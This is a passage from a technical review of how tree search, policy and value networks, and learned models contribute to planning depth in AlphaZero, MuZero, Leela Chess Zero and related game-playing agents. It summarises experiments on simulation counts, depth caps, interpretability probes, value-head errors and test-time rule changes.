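V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible values. If values range from 0 to 333, an α of 0.01 adds as much to the limit as a leaf error of 1.7 points. Model errors can also grow along a line of play. A theorem in *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (2020) includes a factor L for how much the system magnifies a small difference at each step. If the model makes an error of μ per step and L is 1.2, the predicted state can be off by 7.4μ after five steps and 26μ after ten. The paper concludes that a shorter search can reduce the effect of these errors, and it uses a one-step search. Schrittwieser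 and colleagues suggest that model errors may explain why extra simulations help MuZero less in Atari than in Go.

Search can also interfere with training if the value targets ignore what the search found. Efroni and colleagues' follow-up paper examines targets that add n observed rewards to the network's own value for the position reached. With one-step search, each round of training on these targets brings the values closer to the optimal ones. With search to depth D, a round can multiply the distance from the optimal values by as much as γ^n + γ^D, which is 1.96 for n = 10, D = 5 and γ = 0.997. Their remedy is to use the value that the search computed, and MuZero's standard target does something similar.

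Efroni and colleagues also suggest that their remedy could improve AlphaGo Zero, but their result gives little support for that, because AlphaGo Zero's targets contain no network value. MuZero Reanalyze is a better test, because its targets do contain one. It still reached a median score of 731% of the human level, against 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of play. The factor of 1.96 describes the worst case. In Efroni and colleagues' error-free tests, the method also converged without the remedy, though up to about ten times more slowly.

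### Why the search cannot simply reach the end

In principle, a deep enough search needs no value network. Every chess game ends, so a search that followed every line to its end would play perfectly using only the rules. Bertsekas notes that in endless tasks with a discount below 1 and a finite number of states and actions, a long enough search also finds the best policy, whatever the leaf values are.

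For most of a game, there are too many possible lines for this. The table gives the number of lines of each length, assuming the same number of actions at every step.

| Game | Actions | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | up to 18 | 324 | 1.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹² | 50 |
| Chess | about 35 | 1,225 | 53 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 800 |
| Go, at the start | 362 | 131,000 | 6.2 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 800 |

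At AlphaZero's match speed of 60,000 positions per second, searching every line of chess five steps deep would take about 15 minutes, and six steps would take more than eight hours. A chess game of 104 moves, the average in Braun's training run, has about 10¹⁶¹ possible lines. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce that to about 10⁸⁰. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a trade-off in training, where a deeper search needs fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy but the effort per search grows exponentially with depth.

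Even with a discount, the required depth is impractical. Suppose an Atari game has a discount of 0.997 per decision, leaf values are off by up to 10 points, and the best action is better than the next by 0.1 points. An exact search to depth D is certain to choose correctly only when 2 × 0.997^D × 10 is below 0.1. This requires a depth of 1,764 decisions, far more than MuZero can reach with 50 simulations.

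The policy network lets the search go deeper by limiting how many moves it considers in each position. With three moves per position, 800 simulations would cover every line of play to a depth of five moves and some lines to six. With two, they would cover every line to a depth of eight. In an average game of 104 moves, the value network would still have to account for more than 90 moves beyond the opening search.

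## Experiments that vary the amount of search

Researchers have measured how much search helps real programs by removing search from a trained program, changing the number of simulations, and limiting search depth during training. Almost all of these experiments report playing strength or game scores, which are only indirect evidence of how far ahead the programs plan.

### Removing the search from a finished program

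Papers usually report board game results as Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Ratings from different tournaments have different zero points, so only gaps within one tournament are meaningful.

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero in a tournament of Go programs that had five seconds per move. The complete program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. A version without search, which always played the policy head's most probable move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. The version without search was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with a search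 running on 176 graphics processors.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess and also tested the value head alone. Choosing a move with only a value head requires scoring the position after each legal move, which amounts to a complete search one step deep. Every pair of programs played 400 games. Each program also tried 10,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

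| Program | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy head only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value head only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2,299 | 95.4% |

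Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy head and 566 to Leela's. A better network can make up for some missing search, since Leela's value head without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero using 400 simulations.

The network in the last row learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move from 15.3 billion examples. It scores each move once without examining replies, yet it solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations. The solution to a chess puzzle usually depends on what happens several moves later, and the network can take this into account because Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training labels.

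These programs differ in size, training and input. For example, AlphaZero and Leela receive the history of the game, while Ruoss and colleagues' network receives little more than the current position. The comparisons within AlphaZero and within Leela are therefore the most reliable.

Braun measured a whole range of search sizes with a single trained chess network:

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
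|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations gave half of the total gain. Each rating comes from 100 games and is uncertain by about 50 points either way. The two largest searches examined several leaves at once to save time. This can make a search slightly weaker, so the gains at the bottom of the table may be a little too low.

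Braun also compared the moves the program preferred after 600 and 10,000 simulations. They matched in 72.4% of positions. In some of the positions where they differed, the two moves were probably nearly equal in value.

### More simulations than in training

MuZero searches with a learned model, so a longer search could make play worse by relying on predictions further from the positions the model was trained on. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this by varying only the number of simulations used with trained networks.

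In Go, MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. It then played with up to ten seconds per move, 100 times as long. Its strength kept rising with search time, and it matched a version that searched using the true rules of Go.

Running 100 times as many simulations extends the depth a search can cover completely by only about four moves if it considers three moves in each position, or about seven if it considers two. A game of Go can last several hundred moves, so most of the gain in strength from a larger search probably comes from judging nearby lines more accurately.

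On Atari, by contrast, MuZero gained little from larger searches. It trained with 50 simulations per decision, and its mean score over the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then stopped improving and eventually fell slightly. It still played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy head. Schrittwieser and colleagues conclude that by the end of training the policy head had learned most of what the search contributes.

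They also trained networks on the game Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per decision, then tested each one with 50. MuZero learned to play effectively even when trained with six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. A search with six simulations can look at most six decisions ahead, or 0.4 seconds of play. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster and reached much higher scores.

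Another version of MuZero used R2D2's Q-learning objective instead of MuZero's own and did no search, with the same network size and amount of training. It reached the same final score as R2D2, far below MuZero. In the main results for Ms. Pac-Man, R2D2 scored 42,282 and MuZero scored 243,401. Both use a discount factor of 0.997, so a longer discount horizon cannot explain MuZero's advantage.

### Search in training and search in play

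Search can help a program in three places. It supplies the policy targets, it chooses the moves that generate the training data, and it chooses the moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses in eight tasks:

- Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, two Atari games
- Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make mistakes that are impossible to undo
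- Go on a 9×9 board
- three simulated bodies to control: Acrobot (a double pendulum to swing upright), Cheetah (running) and Humanoid (standing)

The version with the least search used only one-step search for its policy targets and chose its moves by sampling from the policy head. Three others added full search for the targets, for the moves played in training, or for both. All four played without search after training. The fifth was standard MuZero, which searches throughout. Hamrick and colleagues scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and standard MuZero gets 100. The table gives the median score for each task, starting with the tasks where search during play mattered least.

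| Task | Full search for both | Full search for targets only | Full search for training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

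The version with only one-step search had a median of 46.7. Full search during training raised this to 90.3, and search during play added the remaining 9.7 points. In most of these tasks, search helped mainly by improving the network.

Acrobot and Go are exceptions. Without search during play, MuZero's win rate at Go against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 72% to 40%. This is a difference of about 230 Elo points, much smaller than the 2,130 in AlphaGo Zero's tournament. But MuZero played on a 9×9 board with 150 simulations, whereas AlphaGo Zero played on the full board with five seconds per move.

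In training, MuZero uses search both to choose moves and to produce policy targets, and these uses also matter to different degrees. A version that used full search for the moves but a one-step search for the policy targets solved no Sokoban puzzles, though it did slightly better than standard MuZero in Hero and Minipacman.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave the trained programs up to 625 simulations per decision in every task except Go. Over these seven tasks, standard MuZero scored 7.4 points higher than the policy head alone. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the standard number, possibly because errors accumulate in the learned model.

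Replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, added a median of only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where scores more than doubled at 625 simulations. This gain probably overstates what a better learned model could achieve, because the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which a player can't tell from the few frames MuZero was given.

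### Limiting the depth of the training search

Hamrick and colleagues also capped the depth of the search during training at one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They then tested the policy head without search to measure how much the network had learned from shallow or deep searches.

The cap made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, a cap of two steps (in Go, one move by each player) was enough for reasonable play.

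The table shows how consistently scores rose with depth. A rank correlation of 1 means deeper search always gave a higher score, and −1 means it always gave a lower one. The correlation does not measure how large the differences were. The table also gives each task's discount factor, which Hamrick and colleagues did not vary.

| Task | Discount factor | Discount horizon (steps) | Rank correlation of score with depth |
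|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1 | no limit | 0.96 |
| Sokoban | 0.99 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Acrobot | 0.995 | 200 | 0.55 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.995 | 200 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid | 0.995 | 200 | −0.01 |
| Cheetah | 0.995 | 200 | −0.14 |
| Hero | 0.995 | 200 | −0.27 |
| Minipacman | 0.97 | 33 | −0.88 |

The correlations for Humanoid, Cheetah and Hero are too weak to distinguish from chance. Deeper search helped most consistently in Go, the task with no discount, and hurt most consistently in Minipacman, the task with the shortest horizon. The discount cannot be the only thing that determines how useful depth is, since deeper search helped in only two of the five tasks with a discount factor of 0.995.

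Another experiment tested whether the search needs to choose moves with the pUCT rule at every step. The program used the rule only for the first few steps of each simulation and then followed moves sampled from the policy head. Using the rule only for the first step worked as well as using it throughout, except in Go. A search that uses the rule only for the first step doesn't need to store a tree.

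The number of simulations had a stronger effect than search depth. Scores rose with more simulations in every task, although in many tasks the largest numbers hurt performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned well with only two simulations per decision.

### Search without the policy head

In all these experiments, the policy head guided the search towards plausible moves. Hamrick and colleagues removed this guidance from the trained programs by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before moving to the next. The search then chooses the action that leads to the highest value found.

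Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations cover every first action, 30 cover every sequence of two, and 155 cover every sequence of three. The program did far worse with any of these searches than when it simply followed the policy head. Scores also collapsed in the other tasks, even with the real simulator, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head is least accurate for actions the program rarely takes, the same weakness Hallak and colleagues found in Rainbow.

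The chess tournament gave the opposite result, since AlphaZero's value head alone was 215 points stronger than its policy head alone. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why. One possible reason is that a bad chess move is easy to score because it often loses a piece within a move or two. In a game like Sokoban, where rewards are rare, neighbouring positions have similar values, so a small error in the estimates can change which move is chosen.

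Search also did little to make up for a network trained on too few situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, up to 125 simulations helped very slightly, and larger searches lowered scores sharply. With the real simulator the gains were larger, especially for programs trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained directly on the new mazes, then started to fall at 3,125 simulations.

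### Strong play and failed puzzles

An agent can play well and still miss distant consequences. In the game 4-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to line up four wins. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* (Lin, 2024) reports that a strong AlphaZero agent failed 93% of a set of 4-in-a-row puzzles. A conference version, *Limitations in planning abilities in AlphaZero* (Lin, Lake and Ma, 2024), gives a failure rate of 45%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures are high for a strong agent. Adding features inspired by human players to the policy and value outputs improved puzzle accuracy by 15% in one version and 13% in the other.

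### Exchanging training for search

Training and search both raise playing strength, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs with different amounts of computation on boards of up to 9×9 and tested them with different amounts of search. A program trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search.

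The exchange ends once the search examines only a single position, because the program is then playing from its network alone and its search cannot be reduced further. Jones's boards were also small, so the rate may differ in larger games.

Braun trained a smaller chess network on positions and search results that the full program had stored. It had about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the full network. The small network needed 100,000 simulations per move to reach a rating of 2,873, about the same as the full network reached with 1,000, although each of its simulations took less computation.

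More search did not clearly close the gap between the two networks either. The full network led by 417 points when both used 10,000 simulations and by 378 when both used 100,000. With an earlier pair of networks, the gap widened with more search, from 176 points at 25 simulations to 258 at 250.

More accurate search targets don't always produce a stronger network. Braun tried a controller that spent more simulations on positions where they seemed likely to change the result. With about the same total search, its policy targets were closer to those of a much deeper search, but the programs trained this way were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones with a fixed number of simulations. More than a third of the positions received only about 36% of the usual search, so their targets stayed close to what the network already predicted and it learned little from them. A network's strength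 therefore depends on how search is distributed over training as well as on the total amount.

### Strength and reach

A program can gain 500 Elo points from search without taking more distant consequences into account, for example by making fewer mistakes that lose a piece two moves later. Braun's rating curve and AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points are therefore strong evidence that search matters, but weak evidence about how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect the choice of move.

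Three of the results bear more directly on how far ahead the programs plan, because in each the network must have supplied information about events beyond the search. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved puzzles without searching, so it chose moves without examining their consequences. MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man with searches that could not look more than 0.4 seconds ahead. In most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, programs trained with two-step searches did nearly as well as those trained with deeper ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, two steps last about an eighth of a second, while the discount horizon of 200 steps is about 13 seconds. A program that gave no weight to anything after the first eighth of a second could hardly play the game well.

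Even these results don't measure the longest delay that can change a choice. Ms. Pac-Man gives points almost continuously, so a program can score well by looking only a few seconds ahead. The puzzles involve sequences of only a few moves.

None of these experiments varies the discount factor and the search depth independently. Schrittwieser and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997 for all Atari games. AlphaZero and the Go programs use no discount. Braun changed the number of simulations but kept the program's two discounts fixed, and Hamrick and colleagues used one discount factor for each task. Other researchers varied the discount in programs that don't search, such as R2D2 and Agent57. Jiang and colleagues varied both, but in separate experiments on different problems, and they measured reward, not how far ahead the programs planned.

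To separate the effects of discounting and search depth, an experiment could train programs with several discount factors and several depth caps. Each program would choose between two rewards, and its reach would be how long the later reward can be delayed before the program switches to the earlier one. If the value head is accurate, the reach for a given pair of rewards should change with the discount factor but not with depth. If it also changes with depth, the value head must be misjudging the later reward, and the search must be correcting part of the error.

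An experiment would have to vary search depth separately in training and in play. A program trained with shallow searches plays different games and so learns different values, which could affect how far ahead it plans even if every program used the same search when tested. Hamrick and colleagues' experiment varies depth only in training, because the programs they tested chose their moves without search.

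## What the networks have learned about the distant future

The value target trains the network to predict a result that may be a hundred moves away, but the network may not learn to do so. To check, some researchers have looked inside a trained network for signs that it computes future moves, and others have compared its scores with results they can calculate exactly.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

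A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are called activations. A probe is a small separate model that predicts a fact about the input from one layer's activations. If a very simple probe succeeds, the layer already holds that fact in a form that later layers can easily use.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on AlphaZero's chess network, which has 20 blocks of layers. They sampled positions from 100,000 archived games and tested many chess concepts. Some, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. As a control, they also trained probes on the network's raw input, to separate what the network computes from what the board already shows.

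One of the concepts is whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes predicted this accurately, and their accuracy rose from block to block. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

The probes' mistakes also suggest that AlphaZero's activations include the gain from a capture before it is played. One probe predicted Stockfish's evaluation of a position from the activations of the tenth block. Among its largest errors were 12 positions that it scored as better for White than Stockfish's evaluation function did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a possible capture because Stockfish's search will examine it.

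Looking one move ahead is far from enough to predict the result of a whole game, but a value network can estimate the result without computing the moves in between. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from concepts such as piece count, king safety and mobility. Piece count was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A badly protected king can lead to a loss many moves later. A network can learn how often such weaknesses lose games without working out how the attack will go, provided its training games contained enough similar positions.

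A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not whether the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only correlation.

### Later moves inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a network uses the information it represents. They ran the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without search. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

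The experiments number the moves of both players in the best line of play. The first is the move to be chosen, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller version does not, since these are more likely to require look-ahead.

In the first experiment, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed while the smaller network barely reacted. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. A large drop in the correct move's probability means the network was using the information stored there. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands cut the log-odds of the correct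 move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the 61 less relevant squares cut the log-odds by 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

The second experiment examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Deleting this single link reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

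Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the square where the third move lands, given the square where the first move lands. It succeeded in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The 92% applies to a selected set of puzzles, each with a single best line, and Leela solves all of them. In 83% of them the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results were weaker for the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues do not argue that Leela looks ahead in every position.

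*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for each later move by the player. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than on a random network, and Cruz places that move near the limit of what the network can represent. The same head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. These effects varied greatly in strength with the type of puzzle, and some heads responded mainly when the line ended in checkmate.

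Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so it seems to weigh more than one line at once. Cruz cautions that these methods cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters little for how far ahead the network looks, since a move several steps away affects its choice in either case.

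### Why tree depth is an incomplete measure

When a simulation stops five steps deep, the network's priors and score for that leaf can depend on moves several steps beyond it, which a count of the steps in the tree leaves out.

The network's own look-ahead cannot simply be added to the depth of the search tree. Cruz's seven-move figure comes from puzzles with forced lines, and a quiet position may have no particular seventh move to represent. The value head predicts the final result directly, so it has no comparable limit in moves. Its accuracy depends on the kind of position, so no single number of steps describes its look-ahead.

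Leela's policy head also learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so a line that once took hundreds of simulations to find can influence the priors in a single network pass. Two programs with equally deep search trees can therefore look ahead by very different distances.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network can also compute the right continuation and then choose another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of each layer of Leela's network directly into the policy head, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the output from a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solves.

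The network still represented the future moves in the forgotten puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test this, they adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

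In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the position after the correct move a better score than the position after the policy head's chosen move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. On these puzzles, the search only needs enough simulations for the value head's scores to outweigh a bad prior, and does not need to look further ahead than the network.

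*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler mistake in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the policy head gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers broke the network's computation into small interpretable features and traced the error to features that overrated the defensive role of a pawn on g2. AlphaZero's search would get the true result from the rules the first time it tried the queen move.

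### Values that contradict the policy

In small games, researchers can calculate the true result of every position and compare it with the value head's prediction. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues did this for AlphaZero in tic-tac-toe in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). The program learned to play perfectly, but its value head was badly wrong about many positions. In one example, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

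The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues report an average squared error of 1.44 when the value head has to generalise. The worst possible error is 4, and always predicting a draw would give at most 1, so the value head did worse in these positions than that constant prediction would have.

Connect Four and 4×4 tic-tac-toe have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues searched for errors by making AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move that its search rated worst. This led to positions that self-play had explored little. They kept every position near the end of a game where the value head's squared error was above 1, meaning it gave a won position a negative score or a lost one a positive score.

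| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Badly scored positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared error in them, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Average squared error in them, after modified training | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Contradiction between policy and value, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Contradiction between policy and value, after modified training | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The averages for AlphaZero are high partly because Grupen and colleagues kept only positions with large errors. The number of these positions is more informative, because they are all near the end of the game, where the result should be easiest to predict.

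In the modified training, the program sometimes chooses its move with the value head alone, by comparing the positions after each legal move, so mistakes in the values affect the games it learns from. It also trains on mirrored, rotated or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value differs most from the original's.

The value errors are better evidence of a weakness than the contradiction scores. The contradiction score compares the search's move probabilities with probabilities computed from the value head's scores. Those scores lie between −1 and +1, a range too narrow for the formula to produce probabilities that match a confident policy, even when the value head is perfect. If one of five moves wins and the other four lose, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 65%, so a policy that always plays it has a contradiction score of 0.43. Grupen and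 colleagues also trained a version that started from random positions and learned nearly perfect values for tic-tac-toe, yet its contradiction score was higher than that of ordinary AlphaZero.

Both kinds of error can go unnoticed while the program plays well, because the search corrects many of them and the program rarely reaches the positions where its values are least accurate. The strong AlphaZero agent that failed many of Lin's 4-in-a-row puzzles may be another example, but that study does not show which part of the program caused the failures.

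### Fortresses and ring-shaped groups

When the value head misjudges a whole type of position, search corrects the error only if it can reach a position outside that type. One example in chess is the fortress, a drawn position in which the side with more pieces cannot make progress. Suppose White has a king, an h-pawn and a light-squared bishop, and Black has only a king on h8. White is four points ahead in material, but the game is a draw because h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it and White cannot drive the king out of the corner.

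A value head that relied mainly on material would score this position as a win. Every position White can aim for has the same material, so every leaf of the search would get about the same score. The fifty-move rule makes the game a draw only after 100 steps, which is too far ahead for any practical search to reach. Stalemates and repeated positions can come sooner, but White can avoid them, and the search would do so because they score lower.

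AlphaZero's training target is correct for a fortress, because every position in a drawn game is labelled 0. A network that has seen many fortresses can therefore learn the right score. Chess programs are more likely to mistake a fortress for a win when its arrangement of pieces seldom occurs in training.

KataGo has a similar weakness in Go. It misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. An opponent can lead KataGo into building such a ring around a small group and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Grupen and colleagues cite this attack, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, and note that amateur players can easily counter the moves that beat KataGo.

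More search helps KataGo only if its simulations reach the capture, or a position close enough to it for the value head to predict it. Until then, each extra simulation returns the same mistaken score, so averaging over more leaves doesn't correct the error.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

MuZero can fail in one more way, because the positions in its tree come from a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how accurate that model is. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the same actions earned.

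The models' predictions for the agents' own policies were almost exact over the first few steps. The error grew with each further step, up to the unroll length of ten steps in the control tasks and five in Breakout. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four actions in the other tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play. In the control tasks, a model from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better policy that the same agent learned later. This limits how much the search can improve play, since it may miss a better policy if the model evaluates it inaccurately.

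This pattern arises because MuZero's training unrolls the model only along actions that it took, so nothing corrects the predictions for other actions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's loss also brings the model closer to giving the correct value for the policy that collected the data. The theorem does not cover other policies.

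He and colleagues then tested planning with the model alone. They replaced the value head with a fixed number of steps of random play inside the model. When they also removed the policy head's priors, so that the search had no preference among the actions, planning failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. In the pole task it worked partly but was much worse than the same search with the real simulator. Because this test used no value head, the gap in the pole task must come from the model, whereas errors in the value head could explain why Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search failed.

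With the priors restored, planning beat the policy head alone in both control tasks, though by less than with the real simulator. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy head. The priors keep the search on familiar actions, which protects MuZero from errors in both its model and its value head.

This may be compatible with the finding in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that the model's value errors in Pong levelled off over hundreds of steps. That paper studied networks with two additions to MuZero's training. One makes the hidden states good enough to reconstruct the screen, and the other pulls each predicted hidden state towards the one computed from the real screen. Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss hardly changed MuZero's scores but made its model more faithful, so the Pong result may make standard MuZero look more accurate than it is. An error that levels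 off can also still be large, and the narrow range of values in Pong is enough to stop the error from growing for long.

These errors matter for distant rewards as well as near ones. At a leaf five steps deep, the value head scores a hidden state that the model produced. If that state is inaccurate, the estimate of all rewards after the leaf is based on inaccurate information.

### A rule that changes after training

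Suppose AlphaZero has learned a board game that ends 50 steps from now, when the player with more pawns wins. After training, the designers reverse the rule so that the player with fewer pawns wins. They update the simulator that the search uses but do not retrain the network. White can now either capture a pawn or make a quiet move.

The value head still predicts results under the old rule. It scores the capture at +0.4 and the quiet move at 0, but the correct scores under the new rule are −0.4 and 0. Searches 10 and 40 steps deep both choose the capture, because the value head scores all their leaves. The new rule affects the choice only through simulations that reach step 50, where AlphaZero takes the result from the simulator instead of the value head.

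A single simulation of that length is not enough, because the search averages its scores. If a fraction f of the simulations through the capture reach the end and return −0.4 on average, while the rest return +0.4, the average is

0.4 × (1 − f) − 0.4 × f = 0.4 × (1 − 2f)

The capture's average falls below the quiet move's only when more than half of the capture's simulations reach the end of the game. With 800 simulations and several moves to consider at each step, that is impossible 50 steps before the end. The program plays towards the wrong goal for 42 steps, then starts trying to lose pawns about eight steps before the end, when the search can cover every line if it considers two moves per position.

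Under the new rule, the end of the game can influence only choices within roughly the search depth, whereas before it could influence a choice 50 steps earlier whatever the depth. Retraining would restore the longer distance. AlphaZero's first games under the new rule would correct the label of every earlier position in those games, but targets like MuZero's in Atari would need about five rounds of training to carry the change back 50 steps.

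Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, ran a similar experiment. Their agent crosses an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through gaps in two walls, and gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.95. They trained it with the gap on the left in one wall and on the right in the other, then moved the gaps. The search's simulator included the new layout, but the network received only the agent's coordinates, so it could not detect the change.

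Standard AlphaZero did badly when the two gaps swapped sides, and relatively large search budgets did not help. Dropping the policy head's priors improved results for some of the smaller changes, but they were still far below the best method's because the value head's scores were out of date.

The failure comes from how the search handles an old value that is too high. Suppose the network scores the square in front of a closed gap at 0.8, while the new route is worth 0.4. Walking into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so only the discount lowers the score, by 5% per attempt. A simulated line would need 14 consecutive attempts for its score to fall below 0.4. The search can use most of its simulations this way without revealing that the goal lies in another direction.

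Tamassia and Böhmer's version removes the exploration bonus from the search formula, keeps the useful part of the tree from one decision to the next, and stops simulated lines from returning to squares they have already visited. These changes make the tree much deeper for the same number of simulations. The new version solved every layout, even with few simulations. Without the ban on revisits, its performance fell to nearly zero in the swapped layouts. In a test with 512 simulations from a single square, the search without the ban never got past the obstacle.

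The study's standard AlphaZero is somewhat weaker than DeepMind's because it rebuilds its search tree from scratch at every step. The mazes are also tiny, and a search that reaches the goal in an 8×8 grid might cover only a small part of a chess game. But the result fits the thought experiment, since the outdated network misled the program until the search reached the goal.

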